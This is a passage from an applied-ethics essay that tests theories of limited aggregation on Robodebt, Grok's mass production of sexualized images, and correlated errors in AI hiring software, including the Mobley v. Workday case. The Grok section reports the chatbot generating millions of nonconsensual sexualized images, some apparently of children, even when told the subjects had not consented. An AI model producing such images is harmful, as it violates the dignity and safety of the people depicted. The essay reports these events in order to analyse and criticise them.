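The government settled a class action in 2020 and cancelled every debt based on averaging. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the settlement covered more than A$720 million in money wrongly collected, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the victims went back to court and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court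 approved that settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company that financed the lawsuit had appealed over its share of the payout (*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government plans to exempt the compensation of about 125,000 victims from tax and income tests, according to AAP News (*Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

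On the four-step ladder, a false debt of a few thousand dollars is probably a moderate harm to someone on benefits, even if she gets the money back years later. Losing a home or suffering a lasting breakdown is a serious harm, and death is a grave one. Repeated demands to the same person may add up to something worse, a problem that is more acute in automated hiring. A limited aggregator has to decide which of these people's claims count, and Voorhoeve's five clauses don't provide a way to decide when one programme causes all these harms.

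### The anchoring problem

Under Voorhoeve's fourth clause, we compare each claim with "the strongest competing claim". Tomlin noticed that this phrase has two readings. He calls the claim we compare others with the *anchoring claim*. We can *anchor by competition*, using the strongest claim on the other side, or *anchor by strength*, using the strongest claim on either side. The two readings give the same result whenever everyone on the same side stands to lose the same thing.

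Suppose an agency has two faulty debt programmes and enough staff to fix only one this year. To leave aside the problems of risk, assume it knows what will happen to everyone if it does nothing. Programme A will drive one person to suicide, and programme B will cause 200 people to lose their homes. The grave claim has a strength of 1,000,000 and the serious claims add up to 2,000,000, so the agency should fix B.

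If 20,000 people with moderate claims join each programme, the result changes. Under anchoring by competition, the moderate claims in A compete only with serious claims. They are one hundredth as strong as those claims, which is strong enough to count, so A's total rises to 3,000,000. The moderate claims in B compete with a grave claim, so they don't count, and B's total stays at 2,000,000. The agency should now fix A, although both programmes gained the same number of equally strong claims. Even if a billion people with moderate claims had joined B, the agency should still fix A.

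Tomlin says this violates *Equal Consideration for Equal Claims*, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight. Some weaker claims even get more weight than stronger ones. A claim of strength 100 counts in A, while a claim of 9,999 in B would not, because it falls just below the threshold for counting against the grave claim.

Anchoring by strength avoids this, since it compares every claim with the strongest one. In the case just described, it ignores the moderate claims on both sides and the agency still fixes B. But suppose that A wrongly bills 20,000 people, who have moderate claims, while B causes 150 people to lose their homes. A's claims add up to 2,000,000 and B's to 1,500,000, so the agency should fix A. The agency then learns that A will also drive someone to suicide. The strongest claim is now grave, so the 20,000 moderate claims no longer count. A's total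 falls to 1,000,000, and the agency should fix B.

Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to rescue a group of people with mild injuries. The crew radios its ethics adviser that one of the group is dying, and she tells them to turn the boat around. Her advice violates what Tomlin calls the *Principle of Addition*, under which merely adding a claim to a group can't make that group less worth choosing over a fixed alternative.

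Robodebt shows how bad this could be. It can be counted, very roughly, as 430,000 moderate claims and three grave ones, and compared with a programme that does serious harm to 400 people. Without the suicides, Robodebt would come first by 43,000,000 to 4,000,000. With them, anchoring by strength gives Robodebt only 3,000,000, so the three deaths would have made it less urgent and the agency should fix the other programme.

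### Can another rule do better?

One repair is to keep anchoring by competition but spread irrelevance, so that if a moderate claim on either side fails the test, no moderate claim counts. Equal claims then have equal weight, but the lifeboat problem comes back. Suppose A contains 150 serious claims and one moderate claim, and B contains 20,000 moderate ones. B wins. But if someone in B is about to die, the moderate claim in A fails against that grave claim, so no moderate claim counts and A wins by 1,500,000 to 1,000,000.

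Spreading relevance instead has a stranger effect, because adding a claim to one side can make that side lose. Suppose A contains a dying person's grave claim and B contains 20,000 moderate claims, so A wins. If one person with a moderate claim joins A, that claim passes the test against B's equal claims. All the moderate claims then count, and B wins by 2,000,000 to 1,000,100. Tomlin fears that no rule can satisfy both principles. If each side's claims are judged by a separate standard, equal claims can be treated unequally. If all claims are judged by the same standard, a new claim can change that standard to the disadvantage of its own side.

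Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, answers that the view's internal logic is sound and that its core principles need only clarification. The most direct defence is to accept anchoring by competition and reject Tomlin's idea of equal consideration. Two people with the same moderate claim are in different positions if one has to justify herself to someone who will lose a home and the other to someone who will die. Both claims face the same test, but only the first is strong enough, relative to the claim it competes with, to pass.

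That is a reasonable reply to one person with a moderate claim in B. It is harder to explain to the people who will lose their homes, since they already outweighed the dying person before any moderate claims were added. Anyone who defends anchoring by competition in this way has to accept that the agency abandons the people losing their homes because 20,000 people with lesser claims were added to the other side, even if far more such people were added to their own.

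### Matching claims one against another

Tomlin's two rules are both forms of *global relevance*, on which a claim either counts in the whole decision or doesn't count at all. In 2019, Victor Tadros suggested a solution called *local relevance*, on which a claim can be too weak to weigh against one competing claim and still strong enough to weigh against another. For example, a moderate claim can't outweigh a death, but it can offset a lost home in the same decision.

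Aart van Gils and Tomlin turned this idea into a procedure, which van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, calls Sequential Claims-Matching. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Find the strongest kind of claim in the decision and cancel equal claims on the two sides one for one.
2. If some of these claims remain, look for weaker claims on the other side that are relevant to them. If those can't outweigh them, the side with the stronger claims wins.
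3. If they can, set aside the stronger claims along with just enough of the weaker ones to match them.
4. Repeat the process with whatever is left until only one side has any claims.

In one choice, A has one grave claim and 20,000 moderate ones, and B has 200 serious claims and 20,000 moderate ones. A hundred of B's serious claims match A's grave claim, and the other hundred match 10,000 of A's moderate claims. That leaves A with 10,000 moderate claims and B with 20,000, so the agency fixes B, as it would have done before the moderate claims were added. In the lifeboat case, a hundred of B's 150 serious claims match A's new grave claim, and A's moderate claims easily outweigh the other fifty. The agency still fixes A, so the procedure gives the right verdict in both of Tomlin's cases.

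But the order of matching can affect the result when more than one kind of claim is available to match a stronger one, and van Gils finds several plausible orders that give different answers. Real harms also don't divide evenly. If two and a half lost homes equalled a death, half a lost home would be left over, and somebody would have to decide whether small claims need to be relevant to half the loss or to all of it.

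Joe Horton's 2018 article "Always Aggregate" raises a more serious objection. Suppose A contains one grave claim, a death, and B contains 20,000 moderate claims, so the agency fixes A. Then add 200 serious claims to each side. A hundred of B's serious claims match the death, and the other hundred cancel a hundred of A's. A is left with a hundred serious claims, worth 1,000,000. B's moderate claims are relevant to those and outweigh them, so the agency fixes B. Adding equal claims to both sides has made the agency put many moderate claims ahead of the person facing death, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

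Van Gils also describes a version called Strongest Decides, in which we match claims in whatever way favours the person with the strongest claim. She would cancel the 200 serious claims on each side against each other, leaving only moderate claims, which are too weak to count against hers. That solves Horton's case, but on the ladder it brings back Tomlin's first case. If A has one grave and 20,000 moderate claims and B has 200 serious and 20,000 moderate ones, she can match A's moderate claims against all of B's serious ones. That leaves only B's moderate claims against her, so the agency fixes A.

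### Steuwer's veto

Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, combines local and global relevance in a theory called Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims. He starts from the idea that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to help. We can respectfully tell a dying person that we were saving many others from paralysis, but not that we were preventing headaches. He draws two conditions from this. Under the local condition, a claim can balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. Under the global condition, anyone with a strong claim can veto counting any kind of claim that is irrelevant to hers, if counting it would mean that we don't help her.

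In Horton's case, the person facing death vetoes the moderate claims. Without them, A has one grave and 200 serious claims against B's 200 serious ones, so the agency fixes A. In Tomlin's lifeboat case, the moderate claims are on her side, so she has no reason to veto them. In Tomlin's other case, B's serious claims already outweigh hers, so she would lose either way and can't complain that we counted the moderate claims.

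Under the veto, moderate claims count when they help the person with the strongest claim but not when they would defeat her. Steuwer defends this because we owe her the most careful explanation. He also denies that it violates Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, since in any given choice either all the moderate claims count or none do. But Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, objects that people with weaker claims are then merely useful to the strongest claimant. An official who told a woman that her false debt mattered only while it helped someone else would be showing her little respect.

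Hart also finds that the veto can make extra deaths on one side a reason to choose the other. On the ladder, suppose A has 150 serious claims and B has 20,000 moderate ones, so the agency fixes B. It then learns that one person in A and two in B will die. B's second death matches a hundred of A's serious claims, and B's moderate claims would easily outweigh the fifty that remain. But the dying person in A vetoes those moderate claims, so the agency should now fix A, even though B has more deaths.

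### Hart's trilemma

Hart's own theory starts from three verdicts that he finds hard to give up. Restated for the agency, they are:

- If each programme will kill one person and B will also waste someone's afternoon, the afternoon shouldn't decide which to fix.
- If each will kill one person and B will also do moderate harm to a hundred people, the agency should fix B.
- If A will kill one person and B will only do moderate harm to a hundred people, it should fix A.

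Hart's example of a harm in the middle is a lost hand. People who think no number of lost hands outweighs a death may still want lost hands to break a tie between two deaths. Global relevance stops lost hands from outweighing a death and a wasted afternoon from breaking a tie between lives, but it also stops lost hands from breaking the tie. Local relevance lets lost hands break the tie without outweighing a death, but it lets the wasted afternoon break the tie too. Hart calls this a trilemma because a theory with only one kind of relevance has to give up one of the three verdicts.

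Hart avoids this with two thresholds. *Competing relevance* determines whether a claim can match another, and *anchoring relevance* determines whether it can decide the outcome once the stronger claims have matched. If we keep one hundredth for the first and choose one ten-thousandth for the second, a moderate claim can't outweigh a death but can break a tie between deaths, while a minor claim can do neither. Hart also matches the claims closest in strength first. In Horton's case, the serious claims on the two sides therefore cancel out, and the moderate ones can't be matched against the death.

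This handles every case so far, but it needs two thresholds, and limited aggregators already had trouble justifying one. Hart suggests that the second concerns a person's claim to an equal chance of rescue, which is weaker than her claim to the rescue itself and so easier to override. That explains why there should be two thresholds, but not where to put them. The lower threshold also lets surprisingly few small harms decide a choice. If one death exactly matches a hundred lost homes, adding a single false debt to the homes decides the choice against the dying person. Steuwer would let her veto this result and would declare a tie.

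The table gives the verdicts in four choices between two programmes, with Hart's second threshold at one ten-thousandth.

| Rule | A: 1 grave, 20,000 moderate; B: 200 serious, 20,000 moderate | A: 1 grave, 20,000 moderate; B: 150 serious | A: 1 grave, 200 serious; B: 200 serious, 20,000 moderate | A: 1 grave; B: 1 grave, 100 moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Fix B | Fix A | Fix B | Fix B |
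| No aggregation | Fix A | Fix A | Fix A | Either |
| Anchoring by competition | Fix A | Fix A | Fix A | Either |
| Anchoring by strength | Fix B | Fix B | Fix A | Either |
| Sequential Claims-Matching | Fix B | Fix A | Fix B | Fix B |
| Steuwer's hybrid view | Fix B | Fix A | Fix A | Either |
| Hart's hybrid view | Fix B | Fix A | Fix A | Fix B |

In all four of these choices, anchoring by competition agrees with no aggregation, and Sequential Claims-Matching agrees with full aggregation. The two hybrid views seem the most plausible but are also the hardest to explain to a minister. Tomlin was willing to accept the relevance view until he found these cases, and then came to think the choice was between full aggregation and some new form of limited aggregation. Van Gils thinks the matching procedure survives Horton's objection but doubts that it can handle choices among three or more separate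 groups, which sexual deepfakes require. He advises followers of Scanlon to prefer a view without limits on aggregation because it is easier to apply.

### Separate offices and divided budgets

Steuwer shows that under every form of limited aggregation, the choice between two groups can depend on how their claims are divided up for comparison. Suppose group A has one grave claim (a death) and 20,000 moderate ones (false debts), while group B has 150 serious claims (lost homes) and a million moderate ones. If one office compares A's death with B's moderate claims and another compares A's moderate claims with B's serious ones, both choose A. If the first office instead compares the death with the serious claims, and the second compares the moderate claims on each side, both choose B. Steuwer's answer is that combining the claims changes what we can justify to each person, since the lost homes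 give us a justification for failing the dying person that the false debts did not. That may be right, but it lets whoever divides up the work influence the outcome, so the agency should at least compare whole programmes.

Agencies can also often help some people in each group. Tomlin points out that claims don't strictly compete when a budget could cover any two of them but not all. Suppose a team has A$1 million. One person at risk of suicide needs only a phone call, a hundred people need rehousing at A$10,000 each, and staff can cancel 100,000 false debts at A$10 each. If we measure every claim against the strongest one, the debts don't count, so after the phone call the team spends everything on rehousing. But the person at risk is already safe, and in a choice between just the debts and the lost homes, the debts would outweigh the homes by ten to one.

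Tomlin's remedy is to settle the strongest claim first, set it aside, and start again with the rest of the money. This works when the team can help the person with the strongest claim. When it can't, because enough serious claims outweigh hers, it isn't clear whether money that might have saved her may be used to cancel debts once those serious claims have been met. Tomlin has found that people disagree about this. Mann argues that the relevance view can extend beyond simple choices between two groups.

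The case for stopping Robodebt didn't depend on any of this, because ending income averaging would have helped everyone it harmed, so its victims' claims didn't compete with each other. They would compete with outsiders' claims if the same auditors could either stop Robodebt or repair a programme that was going to kill five people and harm nobody else. Full aggregation would favour stopping Robodebt, by 46,000,000 to 5,000,000. If all Robodebt's surviving victims had only moderate claims, every form of limited aggregation in the table would favour repairing the other programme, because Robodebt's three deaths are fewer than five and the debts can't make up the difference. But 201 serious claims would outweigh the two extra deaths, and every form would then favour stopping Robodebt. Given what the inquiry heard about people in distress and debt, it would be surprising if fewer than 201 of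 some 430,000 victims had lost something serious, though the average debt of A$4,000 can't show how many did.

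## Sexual deepfakes: harms between the minor and the fatal

An agency that enforces rules on AI usually has more than two programmes to choose from. Under limited aggregation, adding a third programme can change which of the other two the agency ought to choose. This problem arises when some of the harms are far worse than a nuisance but less bad than a death. The harms to people whose faces appear in AI-made sexual images often fall in that range.

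### The Grok episode

Researchers often call making such images without consent "AI nudification". *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies it on the web forum 4chan, where some users post requests and others fulfil them. For a few weeks around New Year 2026, people could get these images without a skilled stranger's help. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has a public account on his social network X. Users could ask it to undress the woman in a photo or put her in a sexual pose, and it would post the result for anyone to see.

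Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.

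The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from some 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualized, which scales up to about three million. It judged that 101 probably showed children, which scales up to 23,338. Because that estimate rests on so few images, sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

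Neither total is a count of victims. The Center included images of people in swimwear or underwear. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, it did not analyse the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits or whether the people in them had consented. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was broader and included a child in a bikini.

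Many images may also show the same person, so there may be fewer people with claims than images. Conger and colleagues mention an older website, Mr. Deepfakes, that hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak, about 11 each. If Grok's users also made about 11 images of each woman, which nobody has shown, the 1.8 million images would depict about 160,000 women.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards, while Grok's app and website kept making sexual content in private. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok made sexualized images even when users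 said the subjects had not consented.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 12 January. The case was still open in October, but Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok app, because British law has gaps in how it covers chatbots. Ofcom says the company restricted the app anyway after the two talked.

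The European Commission was investigating too, and in December Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. By then X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which mentioned Grok. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect the same week.

### Placing the victims on the ladder

Much less is known about what the women suffered than about how many pictures Grok made. Conger and colleagues quote one woman who found a sexualized image of herself on X. She wrote, "Immediately delete this," and said she had not given permission. Her post shows that she was angry, but a regulator would also need to know who saw the image and how it affected her life.

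When a realistic, explicit deepfake reaches the victim's colleagues, family or classmates, no one can reliably delete every copy, so she may meet it again years later, at a job interview or in a new relationship. Some viewers will think it is a real photograph. Even those who know it is fake have seen it, and she has to deal with them every day. By Khan and Prithula's tests of duration and reversibility, her loss is comparable to months in jail, which is a serious harm on the ladder. In many cases, it seems right to treat her claim as serious, with a strength of 10,000.

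Some of the Grok images do less harm. If an anonymous account posts a fake image of an actress in a bikini and X deletes it the same day, she has been wronged, but her loss may be minor or moderate. The harm is greater when the victim is a child, who has less power to respond and longer to live with the image. Someone may also use it to extort money or more images from her. If a victim kills herself because of such an image, her claim is grave.

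Voorhoeve's sympathy test makes the middle placement harder to defend. Suppose a convincing sexual video of you will reach everyone you know, and you can stop it only by leaving a stranger to die. Plenty of people would say you must save the stranger. If they are right, your claim is less than one hundredth as strong as the stranger's, and no number of such videos outweighs a death. Someone who thinks you may protect yourself, perhaps because the video would end your career and damage your health for years, can still class the claim as serious. The test doesn't settle the matter, but it shows how much a victim must stand to lose before her claim counts against a life.

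### Three programmes and one budget

Suppose an enforcement agency can fund one of three programmes and knows what each will achieve. The chatbot programme will make a company repair a fault that would otherwise kill one user. The deepfake programme will get sexual images removed before they spread, sparing 200 people a serious harm. The accounts programme will help 30,000 people whom platforms have wrongly banned, each with a moderate claim. Within each programme, everyone's claim is equally strong, so the anchoring problem from Robodebt does not come up.

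The deepfake programme beats the chatbot programme by 2,000,000 to 1,000,000, because serious claims are just strong enough to count against a death. The accounts programme beats the deepfake programme by 3,000,000 to 2,000,000, because moderate claims are just strong enough to count against serious ones. But moderate claims do not count against a death, so the chatbot programme beats the accounts programme by 1,000,000 to zero. Each programme therefore loses to one of the others, so the agency should have preferred a different programme whichever one it funds.

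A full aggregator funds the accounts programme, an opponent of aggregation funds the chatbot programme, and neither runs into circles. A limited aggregator can escape this particular circle by changing the threshold. At one ten-thousandth, moderate claims count against a death and the accounts programme wins outright. At one fiftieth, no step on the ladder counts against the next one up, and the chatbot programme wins. But real harms don't come in steps of a hundred, and with finer steps the circle returns. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, points out that ruling out circles entirely would require a break somewhere between a headache and a death. No number of harms just below the break could outweigh harms just above it, even though the two were almost indistinguishable.

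### Why critics think the circle is fatal

Derek Parfit considered a mixed view of this kind in "Justifiability to Each Person" (2003), and Privitera reports that Parfit rejected it because of a problem with such circles. John Halstead's "The Numbers Always Count" (2016) discusses a similar case. A moral theory should determine which programmes the agency may fund, but each programme in the circle is worse than another. If an option is forbidden whenever a better one is available, the agency is not permitted to fund any of them, even though funding nothing would be worse than funding any of them.

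A related objection is the *money pump*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose the agency has already funded the chatbot programme and can switch to the deepfake programme for a small fee. It ought to switch, since the deepfake programme is better. For another fee it ought to switch to the accounts programme, and for a third fee back to the chatbot programme. It then has the programme it started with and less money. If morality requires an agent to do the right thing when the cost is modest, as Privitera thinks it easily does, then the agency was obliged to waste the fees.

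A standard reply is that someone who sees the whole series coming will refuse the first switch, although Wlodek Rabinowicz has argued that foresight does not always protect people whose preferences run in a circle. The agency can also treat the whole series as one choice among three options, as the safety team that kept swapping projects could have done. This works only if limited aggregators have a good rule for choosing among three options.

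### Voorhoeve, Kamm and Tomlin

Under Voorhoeve's rule, a claim's relevance depends on the strongest competing claim under any of the options. When the chatbot programme is one of the options, a life is at stake, so the moderate claims no longer count. That leaves 2,000,000 against 1,000,000, and the agency funds the deepfake programme.

Removing the chatbot programme from the list changes the verdict. No life is then at stake, so the moderate claims count and the agency funds the accounts programme. The agency was never going to fund the chatbot programme, yet including it on the list determined which of the other two got funded. Economists usually treat this as a sign of irrational choice. For example, a diner who picks chicken from a menu of chicken, beef and fish should not switch to beef on hearing that the fish has run out.

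Voorhoeve answers that the options themselves have changed, and a limited aggregator could say the same about age checks. Respect for the dying man requires the agency not to pass him over for trivial claims, but it does not always require saving him, since the agency may owe more to 200 victims of deepfakes. Each pair of options puts different people in competition, so on this account "ought to be chosen over" need not carry over from one pair to the next.

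Before the debate about relevance, Frances Kamm had argued that permissions can work this way. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger's life by giving him a kidney. You may also decline to give the kidney, because the sacrifice is so great. But you may not break the promise merely to spare yourself a sacrifice of that size.

That is a convincing example of a circle, but it relies on a person's freedom to refuse great sacrifices, and the agency would not be making such a sacrifice itself. In Tomlin's example, the utilitarian's choices run in a circle because one candidate minds losing to a particular rival, so the losses depend on who else is competing. In the agency's case, the user with the faulty chatbot loses his life and each banned user loses some weeks of contact, whatever other options the agency is considering. Kamm and Tomlin show that choices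 can run in a circle without contradiction, but the agency still needs Voorhoeve's claim that respect for the dying man changes what the other options amount to.

### Mann's rule for three or more options

Mann accepts that a limited aggregator can answer the charge of inconsistency but thinks that Voorhoeve's rule goes wrong elsewhere. In a version of one of her cases adapted to the agency, a combined programme replaces the accounts programme. It spares 199 people the harm of a deepfake and also helps the 30,000 banned users. The combined programme beats the chatbot programme on its serious claims alone, by 1,990,000 to 1,000,000, and beats the deepfake programme by 4,990,000 to 2,000,000. Since it beats both, it seems obvious that the agency should fund it.

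Under Voorhoeve's rule, however, the life at stake makes the moderate claims irrelevant in every comparison. The deepfake programme then wins by 2,000,000 to 1,990,000, and the agency turns away 30,000 people to protect one more person from a deepfake. The dying man gets nothing either way, and Mann thinks respect for him requires only that nobody count the moderate claims against *his* claim. Once the agency has good reason not to save him, those claims can help it choose between the other programmes.

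She also finds that judging claims across a whole list of options makes it unclear what each person's claim is. Suppose one option saves a man's life but leaves a million people with headaches, and another cures the headaches but lets him die. We should save him. Now add a third option, which nobody would choose, under which he and the million all die. If we measure each person's claim from the worst that could happen to her, both original options now satisfy a million very strong claims. Curing the headaches does slightly more for each of the million, so adding the third option reverses the verdict.

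Mann's alternative is to compare options only in pairs and never to treat a claim as simply relevant or irrelevant overall. If some option loses to no other, the agency should choose it. If there is no such option, it proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside any options that rank below the circle at the top.
2. For each remaining option, look at every option that beats it, and add up those of its own claims that are relevant to the winner's. This sum is its *partial justification*, or what the agency could still say for it to the people it would otherwise have helped.
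3. Where several options beat it, keep the lowest sum.
4. Choose the option whose lowest sum is greatest.

The chatbot programme loses to the deepfake programme, but the agency could defend funding it because it saves a life, which is worth 1,000,000. The deepfake programme loses to the accounts programme, but it prevents 200 serious harms, worth 2,000,000 in total. The accounts programme loses to the chatbot programme, and the harms it prevents don't count against a death, so its sum is zero. The deepfake programme has the largest sum, so the agency should fund it.

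Mann compares this to three boxers who have each won one fight and lost one, where the one who was knocked out has the weakest case for the title. Choosing the programme with the narrowest defeat instead can favour the weakest claims. If there were 300 deepfake victims and 60,000 banned users, the accounts programme would lose by 1,000,000, the chatbot programme by 2,000,000 and the deepfake programme by 3,000,000, so the accounts programme would win the funding.

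Campbell Brown has proposed instead that every option in a circle is permissible, since each beats one rival and loses to another. Mann objects that this allows the agency to help the banned users and let the man die, which is the sort of choice people adopt limited aggregation to rule out.

| Rule | All three programmes | Chatbot programme removed | Combined programme replaces accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
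| Full aggregation | Accounts | Accounts | Combined |
| No aggregation | Chatbot | Deepfake | Chatbot |
| Voorhoeve | Deepfake | Accounts | Deepfake |
| Brown | Any | Accounts | Combined |
| Mann | Deepfake | Accounts | Combined |

### Can the agency use any of this?

Mann's rule gives the most plausible answers in the table, and an official could apply it with a spreadsheet. Getting the figures would be harder. The verdict depends on whether the deepfake programme would spare more or fewer than 100 people a serious harm, and the agency can't work that out from estimates of how many images Grok made. If the number is only 90, the deepfake programme no longer beats the chatbot programme. No other programme does either, so the chatbot programme gets the money. If most of the 200 would suffer only a moderate harm, the circle disappears and the chatbot programme wins easily.

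The shortlist is also open to manipulation. Under both Voorhoeve's rule and Mann's, a platform users' group could win funding for the accounts programme by persuading a minister to remove the chatbot programme from the shortlist. A group campaigning against deepfakes would want to keep some life-saving programme on the list, even one that was bound to lose. Opponents of aggregation and full aggregators, by contrast, change their choice only if the option they favoured is no longer available.

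It is also unclear which programmes the agency should list as options. Its money could in principle go to a hospital and save someone there. If that counts as an option, a life is always at stake, and under either rule the accounts programme can never win, however many people it would help. The practical answer is to list only the programmes that the agency has the legal powers and staff to run, and to publish the list before anyone calculates the results. The list would then include action on a dangerous chatbot but not hospital funding. The banned users could still fairly ask why their chance of help should depend on whether the same agency is responsible for chatbots.

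## Automated hiring: many rejections of the same person

One person's losses can be split among many firms. Suppose someone applies to 20 employers and each turns her down once. No single rejection harms her much, because most applications fail anyway and she can try elsewhere. But if all 20 use the same screening software, and it makes the same mistake about her every time, trying elsewhere doesn't help.

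On the four-step ladder, one wrongful rejection is a minor harm, with a strength of 1. Being shut out of work for years is comparable to losing a home or spending months in jail, so it is at least a serious harm, with a strength of 10,000. If it ruins someone's health and shortens her life, it is a grave harm.

### Two million wrongful rejections

Suppose a million qualified people each apply to the same 20 employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. That makes 20 million applications and two million wrongful rejections. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 employers reject a given person is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the employers all use one model, which always gives the same person the same result, all 20 reject the same 100,000 people and none rejects the other 900,000.

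| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| People with at least one | About 878,000 | 100,000 |
| People with at least ten | About 7 | 100,000 |
| People with all 20 | Practically none | 100,000 |

An auditor who tests any one employer finds the same error rate in both cases, one in ten. Adding up the errors of all 20 employers doesn't reveal the difference either. To find it, she would have to follow individual applicants from one employer to the next, and hardly anyone has the data to do that.

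### Do models fail the same people?

In "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by a single employer does not usually wrong the applicant. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, a person can lose access to a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. Creel and Hellman object to that exclusion more than to the arbitrariness.

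In "Picking on the Same Person" (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues compared how often every model fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, chance alone would lead both to wrongly reject the same 1%, so if both wrongly reject the same 5%, the ratio is five. On standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, models that shared training data reliably had higher ratios. Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups such as races or sexes, so an audit that compares only groups can miss people whom every model fails.

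Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues studied commercial systems in a 2023 paper on "ecosystem-level analysis". Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, they found some inputs that every available system misclassified. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already classified correctly. None of the datasets came from hiring, though, and being mislabeled by three systems is not the same harm as being rejected for three jobs.

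"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compares more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so employers who buy from rival vendors may still reject the same people. Kim and colleagues also had models screen résumés and found effects in line with earlier theory about firms that share an algorithm.

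Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) found one possible cause of such shared errors. Language models tend to pick résumés they generated over others. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If one model dominates the market, people who write their own face this disadvantage at most employers.

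### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

The leading lawsuit about shared hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he already had as a contractor for Hewlett Packard.

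In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleges, they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue *disparate impact*, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

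Lin compared Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him. She thought his case was even stronger because many employers in several industries had rejected him. But she was using his rejections as evidence of bias in the software, which doesn't measure what he lost. A hundred people with one rejection each could have supplied similar evidence.

The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday wanted to admit only people who had applied for many jobs, met the minimum qualifications for all of them and never succeeded. Lin refused because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which a person can suffer without losing a job she would otherwise have got. Someone the software scored once can therefore join, as can someone it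 scored 300 times. The number of times may affect damages, which the court could settle person by person later. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, but Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join.

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to sign up (Winston Cooks, 2026, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers), and more than 15,000 did. In June, Lin allowed claims under Californian law even from people outside the state who had applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that the software's decisions originate in Workday's Californian operations, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability,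 arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

Workday opposed that request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

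Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because people joined the lawsuit after employers kept turning them down, so one would expect rejections from both groups of employers. A better test would compare how often similar applicants succeed with each group. Still, Workday is right that a long run of rejections doesn't prove a shared error, since a popular job has hundreds of applicants and nearly all of them are rejected whatever software the employer uses.

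### Why opponents of aggregation can add here

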